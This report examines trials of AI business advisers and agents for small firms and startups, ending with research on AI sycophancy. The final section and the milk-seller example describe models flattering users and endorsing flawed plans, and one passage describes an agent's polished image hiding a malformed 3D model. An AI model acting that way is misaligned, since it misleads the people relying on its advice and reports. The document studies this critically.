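| Helps only the weak firm, by 15% | 115 | 200 | 1.74 |
| Has the effects estimated in Kenya | 90 | 230 | 2.56 |
| Hurts the weak firm and does nothing for the strong one | 90 | 200 | 2.22 |

With the Kenyan estimates, the two firms together earn 320 shillings instead of 300. A government that looked only at the total would call the adviser a success, even though the ratio of their earnings had risen from 2 to 2.56. The strong firms' gain is the less certain finding, but the last row shows that the gap widens even if that gain was due to chance.

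These gaps are in earnings rather than productivity, because the researchers ranked owners by revenue and profit without adjusting for how much labour, stock or equipment they used. A well-run kiosk could therefore rank below a badly run wholesaler. The trial shows that owners who earned less did worse with the assistant. Many of them probably did run less productive firms, but the researchers didn't measure productivity.

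### The same suggestions, different choices

Weaker owners used the assistant about as much as stronger ones. In both groups, nearly nine in ten asked it something, and the typical user sent eight or nine messages, about one a week. They asked about similar topics and received answers of similar length. The median user in each group received 15 suggestions. These similarities are not surprising, because GPT-4's only information about a business was what its owner typed.

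The groups differed in what they did next. In the follow-up surveys, the researchers asked owners to describe any changes they had made to their business, and then searched the answers for certain words. After adjusting for the length of the answers, they estimated how many owners in each group mentioned discounts or advertising, and how many mentioned the AI:

| Owners who mentioned | Low performers, no AI | Low performers, AI | High performers, no AI | High performers, AI |
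|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts or advertising | 41% | 53% | 55% | 50% |
| The AI assistant | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 11% |

High performers with the assistant also used about a fifth more unusual words, such as "headphones" and "detergent", which suggests that their changes were more specific. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that introduced a popular detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

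Otis and colleagues conclude that low performers tended to act on generic advice, while high performers chose ideas that suited their business. Offering a discount, for example, is easy, but it can be an expensive mistake. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, it makes 20. With a 10% discount it makes only 10, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit.

High performers without the assistant did well, even though they mentioned discounts or advertising slightly more often than low performers with it. That weakens this account, because it means discounts and advertising can't be harmful in themselves. They must have been wrong for the low performers' firms, or those owners must have handled them badly, and a word search can't show either. The search also counted any answer containing "offer", so an owner who wrote about offering after-sales service would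 count as a discounter.

Two conversations in the published appendix make the account more believable. In one, a low performer who sold milk had raised the price after the supplier did, and had lost some customers. GPT-4 suggested explaining the increase, adding small gifts, stressing quality, asking customers for patience and offering flexible prices. The seller typed "5" to hear about flexible prices, and the suggestions that followed included "buy one get one free", price cuts on certain days, and a free litre for anyone who bought ten. The free litre amounts to a 9% price cut, even though the seller's costs had just gone up. GPT-4's replies included no questions about what the milk cost or the profit per litre.

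The milk seller then asked the AI advisor what else to sell and chose other dairy products, but could not find a reliable supplier, and customers responded poorly. When the seller reported that yoghurt had failed, the advisor's first new suggestion was to make cheese.

The other conversation is with a high performer who sold fast food beside a minibus terminus, among several rivals. GPT-4 suggested a more distinctive menu, better service, a loyalty scheme, community events and cleaner premises. The owner objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that customers on low incomes might not pay for them, asked how many customers a new menu might lose, and left to discuss the ideas with the team. Later the owner tried some special meals, which earned fair returns, and asked whether to replace the whole menu. GPT-4 advised introducing new dishes one at a time and asking customers what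 they thought. The owner pointed out that answers from passengers passing through wouldn't reliably show what regulars wanted.

Both owners received generic lists of suggestions. The fast-food seller questioned them and got better ones, while the milk seller mostly accepted them and got praise such as "Excellent choice". The trial did not test whether such flattery made a difference. The researchers chose these conversations as examples, and the appendix does not show how either owner's profits changed.

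Many weak firms seem to have acted on the assistant's advice and done worse as a result. If they had mainly lacked knowledge, they should have gained the most from it, and if they had lacked the means to act, they should have ignored it and stayed as they were. The most likely explanation is that they couldn't tell which suggestions suited their own business, a lack of knowledge that more suggestions can't fix.

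### An explanation that changed

Otis and colleagues first explained the result differently, arguing in their February 2024 draft that low performers did worse because they asked about harder problems. A shop close to bankruptcy or a farm in a drought may be beyond the help of any adviser, and trying to save it costs money. They scored each question by whether its wording was closer to a description of a business in serious trouble or of one with few problems. Low performers' questions scored 0.22 standard deviations closer to the troubled description, but the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.10).

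For a later draft, Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict from an owner's questions whether the owner was a low or a high performer. It was right 49% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the larger group (52%). A second program, which used owners' descriptions of their business changes, correctly predicted who had the assistant 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers therefore concluded that the difference between low and high performers arose after they received the advice.

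Both drafts analysed the same conversations, but with different methods. The newer explanation has more evidence, but the older one may still be partly true, since a program trained on data from fewer than 300 owners could easily miss a modest difference in their questions. The researchers came up with both explanations after seeing the results. The survey questions they had planned in advance covered matters such as time management and 16 management practices, including record keeping and budgeting, and showed no clear effect of the assistant. The researchers suggest this is because each owner got different advice, so no single practice changed much.

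The estimated difference between the two groups also shrank from draft to draft, from 0.27 standard deviations to nearly 0.25 in a later abstract and just over 0.20 in the published version, though its direction stayed the same.

### Why narrow tasks gave the opposite result

Earlier experiments had led many people to expect AI to help the weakest most. They covered business writing (Noy and Zhang), customer support (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond) and consulting (Dell'Acqua and colleagues). According to Otis and colleagues, experiments like these found average improvements of up to about 0.4 standard deviations, and weaker workers gained more than stronger ones.

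In those experiments, somebody else had already chosen the task. A customer support worker who gets a good suggested reply can send it almost unchanged, and the customer benefits at once. A shop owner has to work out which problem matters, choose among several remedies, pay for one and carry it out, and may not know for weeks whether it worked.

The same advice can help one owner and hurt another when they have to choose which parts to follow. Suppose an assistant suggests five ideas. Two would raise profits by 10%, one would change nothing and two would reduce profits by 10%. An owner who picks one at random gains nothing on average, while one who can recognise a good idea gains 10%. An owner who always takes the easiest idea loses 10% if the easiest is a harmful one, such as a discount. If all five ideas were good, the choice would hardly matter, and owners with the worst ideas of their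 own would gain the most. Otis and colleagues think the narrow tasks were closer to this case, where all the ideas are good.

More recent evidence from a narrow task is also positive. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI tool scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for a control group. The sample was only 52 students, 16 of them in the control group, and the difference was barely significant. The scores also measure the quality of a written plan rather than sales.

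The contrast suggests that owners may be safer using AI for narrow jobs than for strategy. The American business owners in OpenAI's data use it most often for marketing copy and messages to customers. If the pattern from the narrow tasks holds for these uses, the weaker writers among the owners should benefit most. The Kenyan assistant was different because it was instructed to answer questions with strategies.

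### How much weight the result can bear

Subgroup effects are often flukes, but this one is better supported than most. The researchers registered their plan on 21 August 2023, about two weeks before the typical owner answered the first follow-up survey. They planned to compare owners by earlier performance, gender and how often they used ChatGPT. Only earlier performance made a detectable difference, and it remained significant after they corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.03).

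The choice of scale is a bigger worry. The plan also included versions of the index that reflect percentage changes more than changes in shillings, and these gave the weakest results. The researchers set them aside because owners who reported zero revenue or profit distorted them badly. That is a good statistical reason, but the ratio between firms changes only if their percentage gains differ. If every firm gained 5%, high performers would gain more shillings because they earn more. Measuring in shillings could therefore exaggerate the difference between the groups, though it could not turn a gain for low performers into a loss.

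The owners reported all the revenue and profit figures themselves. The guides did little to guard against flattering answers because hardly anyone seems to have used them, and only one owner mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business. Gratitude might explain part of the high performers' gain, but it would have led low performers to report higher profits, and they reported lower ones.

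It is unclear how familiar the owners were with AI. The article for managers reports that 80% had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool, which contradicts the published appendix, where 36% were using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. The appendix is probably more reliable because it gives separate figures for the two groups (34% with the assistant and 38% without). If it is right, many owners in the control group could also have asked ChatGPT for advice, and the trial would understate the effect of having AI advice compared with having none. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the losses, since the assistant's effect was not detectably different for regular ChatGPT users.

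GPT-4 is now several generations old. A current model would probably write better suggestions, and it might warn a milk seller with rising costs to be careful about discounts. But its advice would still be based only on what the owner told it about the firm. The researchers think it would help to give the assistant a firm's accounts and to add warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins. Holtz told Columbia Business School that the assistant is "just a few tweaks away" from probably helping the great majority of people. That may be true, but the trial did not test any of these tweaks.

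The follow-up lasted only about two months. Owners pay for advertising immediately, but the customers may come later, so some of the low performers' losses may have been temporary. Some of the high performers' gains may also have come from taking customers from rivals outside the trial, which would not increase total sales. The 640 owners were spread across Kenya, so they were probably not taking many customers from each other, but the trial can't show what would happen if every firm had an assistant. Otis and colleagues suggest that widespread use could spread good practices, or could make firms more alike and push prices down.

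Nobody appears to have published a replication yet. Similar trials, including one in Kampala that Anderson (2026) describes in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, have no published results yet. Organisations are already offering this kind of advice. The ILO, whose guides served as the placebo in Kenya, now has its own WhatsApp adviser based on its training materials. Tsipursky (2026), in *Africa’s Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count*, reports that 838 entrepreneurs had exchanged more than 64,000 messages with it by July 2026. He points out that these figures measure use, and that separate evidence would be needed to show whether the adviser raised anyone's profits.

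## Whether AI that shows or does the work changes the result

The Kenyan adviser gave owners suggestions that they had to choose among and carry out themselves. This might be easier if owners could copy examples of how other firms have reorganised around AI, or if an AI agent did the work. Researchers have tested the first approach in a large trial, but with ambitious startups rather than weak firms. The evidence on agents mostly covers how well they complete tasks, not how the firms using them perform.

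### Startups that saw how others had reorganised

Kim, Kim and Koning (*Mapping AI into Production*, 2026) randomly divided 515 startups into groups. The startups were in an online accelerator, a programme that trains young companies and introduces them to investors. The business school INSEAD ran the accelerator for about three months from September 2025. The median startup had a team of four. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* reports that before the trial, 53% had launched a product, 55% had customers and about a third had revenue.

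All the startups received about $25,000 in credits for AI services, access to leading models and three hours of technical training a week. The two groups differed mainly in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 control startups studied standard topics, such as how to define an ideal customer or test an idea. The 255 treated startups studied companies that had rebuilt their operations around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after.

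Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes FazeShift, a company that handles customers' unpaid invoices. This job usually takes eight steps, with a clerk moving figures between a spreadsheet, an accounting program, a bank's website and email. An AI tool that drafts the emails would speed up only one step. If a job has ten equal steps, halving the time for one of them saves only 5% of the total. FazeShift automated the entire sequence and left people only the cases that the system flagged.

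The researchers wanted to know whether such examples would help founders find where AI is useful in their own business, which they call the mapping problem. The treated startups did much better than the control group:

| Outcome | Treated startups compared with control |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 instead of 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of launching a product | 4.7 percentage points higher |
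| Chance of gaining paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The extra tasks were internal, such as building products and financial models. Treated founders did not hold more meetings with customers or investors. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that used AI to check compliance and price bids without hiring technical staff. The startup went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme, with four paying customers.

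The increase in uses of AI is the most reliable of these results. The study's preregistration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), lists it as a primary outcome, and human reviewers removed duplicates from the founders' weekly reports. But it is also the least surprising result, since the workshops encouraged founders to look for such uses.

Revenue was only a secondary outcome, and a few successful startups can strongly affect it. Suppose ten control startups earn $1,000 each, while nine treated startups earn $1,000 each and a tenth earns $10,000. The treated group's revenue is 1.9 times as high, although nine of the ten startups gained nothing. The actual gains were less extreme, but they were largest at the 90th percentile and above.

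The researchers also estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This mostly restates the main result, because a 26% increase compounded over the 2.7 extra uses gives 1.87 times the revenue. The estimate also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by leading founders to more uses of AI.

The capital figure is based on how much founders said they hoped to raise. A fall of $220,000, or 39.5%, implies that the control startups wanted about $557,000 on average. Founders who had just studied companies that delayed raising money may have lowered their targets for that reason alone. Another primary outcome, survival six months after the programme, is missing from the March 2026 paper because six months had not passed. In *The Mapping Problem*, thinkingaides notes that the researchers counted completed tasks but did not measure their quality. For example, one startup had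 replaced a part-time designer with AI, which may save money but eventually lose customers.

### Why the startups say little about weak firms

The startups that finished at the top had not necessarily started there, so the large gains at the top don't establish that the strongest startups benefited most, which was the pattern in Kenya. Nielsen reports that the gains were not strongly concentrated among startups that had begun with more success or had technical founders. The effect on winning customers was about 20 percentage points larger for startups that had no customers before, partly because the others had already passed that milestone.

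The workshops may have widened the gap between startups without favouring those already ahead. Some treated startups pulled ahead of the rest, but their earlier results poorly predicted which ones would.

Even the least successful of the 515 startups differed greatly from a typical weak firm. Its founders had joined a demanding programme, so they were already looking for ways to improve. They had free tools and training. With a team of four, they could change how everyone worked without persuading a plant manager or renegotiating piece rates. Many startups also produce software or other digital services, where AI can do much of the work.

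The trial therefore supports the view that firms lack knowledge, but its conditions removed most other obstacles. When founders had the means to act, an hour a week of good examples seems to have made a large difference. An owner with 50 employees and old machines might watch the same workshops and be unable to apply the lessons. People designed and taught the workshops, so it is not yet known whether an AI adviser could choose suitable examples for each firm and present them as persuasively.

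### Practising decisions before making them

An owner who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones may need practice more than examples. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI*, Google Research and a charity that teaches entrepreneurship tested this with 52 students at summer camps for middle and high schools. The treated group worked through business problems with simulated colleagues in conversations of about 20 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI colleagues not to do the work for the student. The colleagues also sometimes proposed a flawed product or stated something false, as a test of whether the student would notice.

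Students in the control group had the same six problems on worksheets and could use ordinary AI tools. The treated students' lead of about seven percentage points on their final business plans is therefore a gain over normal AI use, rather than over no AI. Adjusted for differences between the four camps, the lead was 6.7 points (p = 0.029).

Students who completed more of the exercises had better plans:

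| Exercises completed | Treated students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 59.3% |
| 1–2 | 5 | 65.7% |
| 3–4 | 16 | 69.5% |
| 5–6 | 5 | 79.7% |

Keen students probably complete more exercises and also write better plans, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the exercises. The researchers also planned to compare students' skills before and after the camp, but dropped this comparison because only 24 students had valid scores on both tests.

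These students had no shops or employees, and writing a good plan is easier than making a profit. Take-up could also be a problem. More than a quarter of the treated students did none of the exercises, and in a survey that included other camps, a quarter of users said they did not enjoy the tool at all. Busy owners may have even less patience with an AI colleague that makes deliberate mistakes.

### Trials in Uganda and Tanzania

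Two trials with business owners are under way. In Kampala, Anderson and colleagues gave 166 owners a language model customised to act as a mentor on understanding customers and increasing demand, and are comparing them with 166 owners who did not get it. Owners have access for a year from November 2025, which is long enough to show whether new habits last and whether spending on marketing eventually pays off. The researchers will measure business practices, sales and profits, and track how much each owner uses the model.

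The trial's weakness is that it has only about half as many owners as the Kenyan trial. If their results vary as much and the researchers survey them as often, the margin of error will be about 40% wider, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations either way for the average effect. The trial could easily miss a benefit as large as that of a good training course. The researchers balanced the two groups by previous AI use and experience of mentoring, among other things, but the public plan does not mention comparing weak firms with strong ones.

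The Tanzanian trial is larger, with 1,200 owners, but its research question is narrower. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI to Enhance Financial Literacy* describes four groups. One gets nothing, one gets five recorded lessons about credit, one gets six months' access to an AI chatbot that answers spoken questions, and one gets both. The lessons and chatbot are in Kiswahili and work on basic phones, so the trial can include owners who can't read well or don't have a smartphone.

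This design can show whether the chatbot adds anything to recorded lessons, which are simpler and easier to check for mistakes. If owners with both do no better than owners with only the lessons, the chatbot adds little. If they do better than either of the other groups, the lessons may be teaching owners what to ask. The listed outcomes are financial knowledge, use of credit, and attitudes to technology and business, but not sales or profits, so the results, due in 2027, won't show whether the firms became more productive. Borrowing more could help some owners and hurt others.

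### How much paid work agents can finish

An owner who uses an AI agent may not need to learn the task. In Nigeria, paying an outside provider to do marketing or accounts worked as well as consulting and cost half as much, so an agent that could do the same jobs might help firms that advice does not help.

The Remote Labor Index measures how well agents do real freelance jobs, such as making architectural drawings and advertising videos, analyzing data and building web apps. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. People compare the agent's finished work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work at least as good.

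The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model of that name scored 41.3%, about twice as high as the other models it was compared with.

The rise from 15.8% to 41.3% can decide whether an agent is worth trying. The average project cost about $580. Suppose an attempt by an agent costs $150, the most that the Center for AI Safety allowed for its best model in July, and the owner hires a freelancer whenever the agent fails:

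| Agent's success rate | Average cost per project | Compared with hiring a freelancer at once |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | $641 | $58 more |
| 41.3% | $492 | $91 less |

The break-even success rate is about 26%, which the best agents passed only in the second half of 2026. At a success rate of 41.3%, the owner saves about 16%.

This saving depends on the owner recognising a failure, which can be difficult. For one job in the index, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the finished room, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.25%. An owner who can't open or understand the files may be fooled in the same way. A weak owner would have to judge finished work instead of choosing among suggestions,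 and that could be just as hard.

Agents were about as likely to succeed at projects that took a professional many hours as at short ones, so the length of a job doesn't predict whether an agent will succeed either. An agent may write a program in minutes but fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

Freelance projects also come with a written brief and all the necessary files, whereas employees often have to find out what the boss wants and where last year's figures are. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI models on the regular work of their research organisation, including graphic design and research planning. The two best models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test with newer models and found that none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

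### Which management tasks still need people

None of these tests asked an agent to run a workshop or a mill. But the practices that consultants taught in Mumbai can be divided into work with information, which an agent could plausibly take over, and work that people have to do on site:

| Task | What an agent could do | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising and accounts | Most of the work | Approve spending and handle unusual cases |
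| Reducing defects | Sort the records by type and spot trends | Inspect the goods, record each fault and fix its cause |
| Managing stock | Compare stock with orders and flag old items | Count the stock, store it properly and clear it out |
| Maintaining machines | Plan the work and send reminders | Stop the machines and service them |
| Daily quality meetings | Prepare the figures and list unfinished jobs | Attend, agree on changes and make them |
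| Performance pay | Calculate the bonuses | Agree on fair rules and keep to them |

An agent might be most useful for maintaining good practices. Every night it could update the kind of charts the Mumbai mills stopped keeping, and it could show a new plant manager the past year's records.

But updated charts help only if someone acts on them. A manager who no longer compiles the figures may stop looking at them.

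*AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance*, a registered trial, will directly test agents in business, though with teams of founders rather than established firms. During a short software-building event, some teams will get advanced AI agents and others only basic ones. Judges will assess how original each team's work is and how clear its strategy is. The trial can show whether agents help a team start a product, but not whether they would help a firm with customers and staff produce more with the same inputs a year later.

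### Strong firms adopt first

AI can't help weak firms catch up if they don't use it. According to the École normale supérieure (2026), 20% of firms in the European Union used AI, up from 8.7% two years earlier. The share was 52% among large firms and 17% among small ones. In Canada, the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2026, according to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026).

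AI adoption has also risen fast in developing countries. The World Bank's full World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that larger firms are ahead of smaller ones there too, and that the gaps are wider for more complex kinds of AI. Firms that were already more productive, capable and innovative are more likely to adopt AI and to use it in sophisticated ways. An agent connected to a firm's orders, stock and accounts is more complex than a chatbot, so agents may take longer to reach weak firms.

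Even if AI helped every user equally, unequal adoption could widen the productivity gap. Suppose AI raises a user's productivity by 10%, and strong and weak plants adopt it at the European rates for large and small firms. Average productivity rises by 5.2% among strong plants and 1.7% among weak ones, so the productivity ratio between them, 1.92 in Syverson's typical industry, increases to about 1.99. This is only an illustration, because large firms are not always the more productive ones. The ratio would return to 1.92 once every plant used AI.

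AI's benefits are easy to exaggerate. Firms that use AI are more productive on average, but *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites French evidence that this is largely because already productive firms tended to adopt it. Firms that developed their own AI were an exception.

The main reasons firms gave the World Bank for not adopting AI were a lack of knowledge or information, high costs and a lack of finance. This gives some support to the view that cheap advice would help, because an adviser could explain what AI is useful for. But these are firms' own accounts. An owner who expects trouble from the staff may say that AI costs too much, and one who thinks the firm is fine may lack information because they never looked for it.

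### Early losses in American factories

Adopting AI can also make a firm less productive at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used two US Census Bureau surveys, covering 2017 and 2021, and official records on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. The AI was older than language models, and a typical example was a camera system that learns to spot faulty products.

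Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, even after controlling for many other differences between plants. A method meant to isolate cause and effect produced a much larger estimated loss, about 44%, for plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had staff with AI skills.

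That figure is fragile. An earlier draft by McElheran and colleagues, from April 2025, put the loss at around 60 percentage points. The method compares plants that named a shortage of AI skills as an obstacle with those that did not. But a plant may notice such a shortage only if it has seriously considered AI, and plants that have considered it may be better run in other ways. The 1.33% is a correlation, but it is less sensitive to this problem. Both estimates still point to a loss.

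The researchers found signs of disruption behind the losses. Plants that used AI had more half-finished goods on the factory floor, bought more robots and cut jobs. Older plants lost the most, and roughly half of their loss in TFP was linked to dropping management practices that had worked well for them. In the earlier draft, the researchers attributed about a third of the losses to this and named two of the practices, monitoring performance indicators and production targets. Consultants in Mumbai had spent months teaching managers to do this kind of monitoring.

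Over the following years, early adopters grew faster. Among younger plants, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use went with about 2% higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. These results cover only businesses that survived, so if AI pushed some struggling plants out of business, their losses are missing from the later figures and the recovery looks better than it was.

Older plants are not necessarily weak. A chatbot is much less disruptive than a new inspection system, but an AI agent that changes how orders move through a factory would be more like the inspection system. A strong firm can usually borrow or use its savings to get through a bad year or two. A weak firm may have to abandon the system before it pays off, or close.

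### Sales taken from rivals

Some of what firms gain with AI may be lost by other firms. Suppose a town has two bakeries, each with two bakers and each selling 100 loaves a day. One uses an AI agent to improve its advertising and takes 20 sales a day from the other. It now sells 60 loaves a day per baker, while its rival sells 40 per baker. The first bakery looks 20% more productive than before and 1.5 times as productive as its rival, but the town still buys 200 loaves a day and employs four bakers.

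In a randomized trial, sales taken from a competitor can look like growth. Suppose two bakeries each sell 100 loaves, and AI helps the first take 20 of those sales from the second. If the first is in the treatment group and the second is in the control group, the estimated gain from AI will be 50%, because the comparison is between 120 loaves and 80. If the control bakeries are in other towns and still sell 100 loaves, the estimate will be 20%. In both cases, total output hasn't changed.

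Customers can still raise productivity by switching to a more efficient firm. Suppose the first bakery needs one hour of work for every ten loaves and the second needs two. Moving 20 loaves a day to the first bakery saves two hours of work, which the town can use for something else. Hsieh and Klenow calculated this kind of gain for China and India. But the gain comes from shrinking the weaker firm and doesn't help that firm catch up.

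The 515 startups were spread around the world, so few of them were probably competing with each other. But some of the treated startups' new customers may have come from firms outside the trial, in which case the 1.9-fold rise in revenue overstates the gain to the economy. The same concern applies to the marketing that small American businesses do with ChatGPT. It doesn't apply to savings in production, because a mill that scraps less cloth gets more from the same yarn without taking customers from other firms.

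## Whether flattery changes business decisions

An AI adviser is of little use to an owner with a bad plan unless it points out the plan's flaws. An AI agent that approves of everything could be worse, because it may carry out the plan before anyone has second thoughts. Researchers have measured how far AI models lean towards the user's view. It is less clear whether this makes people's decisions worse, and almost none of the evidence comes from business owners.

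### What counts as sycophancy

Agreeing with the user is sycophantic only when it goes beyond what the facts support. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified.

Suppose a bakery owner tells an AI adviser that her sales grew by 20% last year, from $250,000 to $275,000, and asks which neighbourhood would suit a second shop. The adviser could flatter her in several ways:

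| Form | What the adviser does |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim | Repeats that sales grew by 20%, when they grew by 10% |
| Praising the user | Calls her a born entrepreneur |
| Accepting a faulty framing | Compares neighbourhoods without asking whether a second shop would pay |

Flattery is hardest to notice when an AI accepts the user's faulty framing, because every sentence in the reply may be true. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI models in simulated legal consultations, found that models accepted the client's unchecked version of events and then used sound legal knowledge to support it.

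Reducing one form of sycophancy may not reduce the others. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), researchers altered the internal activity of several models. They could raise or lower agreement with false claims with little effect on praise, and could raise or lower praise with little effect on agreement. An adviser that stops praising its user may therefore still accept her mistakes, and she may not notice. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people rated chatbots in written conversations. They thought less of chatbots that fawned on the user, but had mixed views of those that agreed uncritically.

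### How training on approval can produce it

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

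The last signal can reward flattery, because people sometimes prefer it, as Sharma and colleagues found, and even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose a model approves of an owner's plan half the time and criticises it half the time, and raters prefer the approving answer in 55% of comparisons. In the usual method, the approving answer's advantage in reward is the logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or 0.20. Training multiplies the odds of that answer by

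e^(0.20/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 1, the model ends up approving 55% of the time, just as the raters did. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 to 1 and it approves 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification in an idealised case with unlimited data and perfect training. Real training is messier, so the 88% is only an illustration.

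OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update, fully released on 25 April, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT's flattery. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, one user proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a joke product, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. This is one user's account of a joke, but it shows how strongly ChatGPT could endorse a business idea that almost any friend would have questioned.

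OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had responded well. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it, which it later called the wrong decision.

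Approval may not be where most sycophancy starts, though. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Averaged across the three, the scores were:

| How often the model | After learning from text | After example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
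| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters in personal advice, for example by accepting the user's framing | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before the models were trained on people's preferences. That training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should examine the example answers they choose as well as what users like. The GPT-4o case is consistent with this, because a badly chosen reward can make a model much more sycophantic even if it picked up most of its sycophancy early.

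Human raters also favour agreement less than the usual explanation implies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings. In one, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

The effect was larger after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This complicates business advice, because an adviser needs to know about the owner and the firm to be specific. However, the profiles described people rather than firms, so a firm's accounts might not have the same effect.

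### How much current models flatter

In the widest comparison of models, Conlon and Schwardmann used standard messages that described a decision and mentioned which way the user was leaning. All 102 models, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones, though Conlon and Schwardmann saw no clear trend since 2024.

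Scores from different tests can't be compared directly because one test counts arguments, another counts approvals, and a third counts how often a model abandons a correct answer. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) also reports that none of the studies it reviewed had measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### Two sets of results that seem to conflict

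Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a quarrel and read either an approving or a disapproving reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The table compares people who got approval with people who got disapproval:

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
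|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages refer to average ratings on a seven-point scale. In the live conversations, for example, approval added about one point to people's belief that they were right. People also trusted the approving AI 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

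Conlon and Schwardmann's 1,510 participants, also American adults, each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked for about three minutes to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

If flattery pushes people further the way they already lean, those leaning in opposite directions should end up further apart. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed (82%) expected this. The opposite happened:

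| | Ordinary chatbot | More flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between opposite-leaning people, compared with no AI | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.03 (could be due to chance) |

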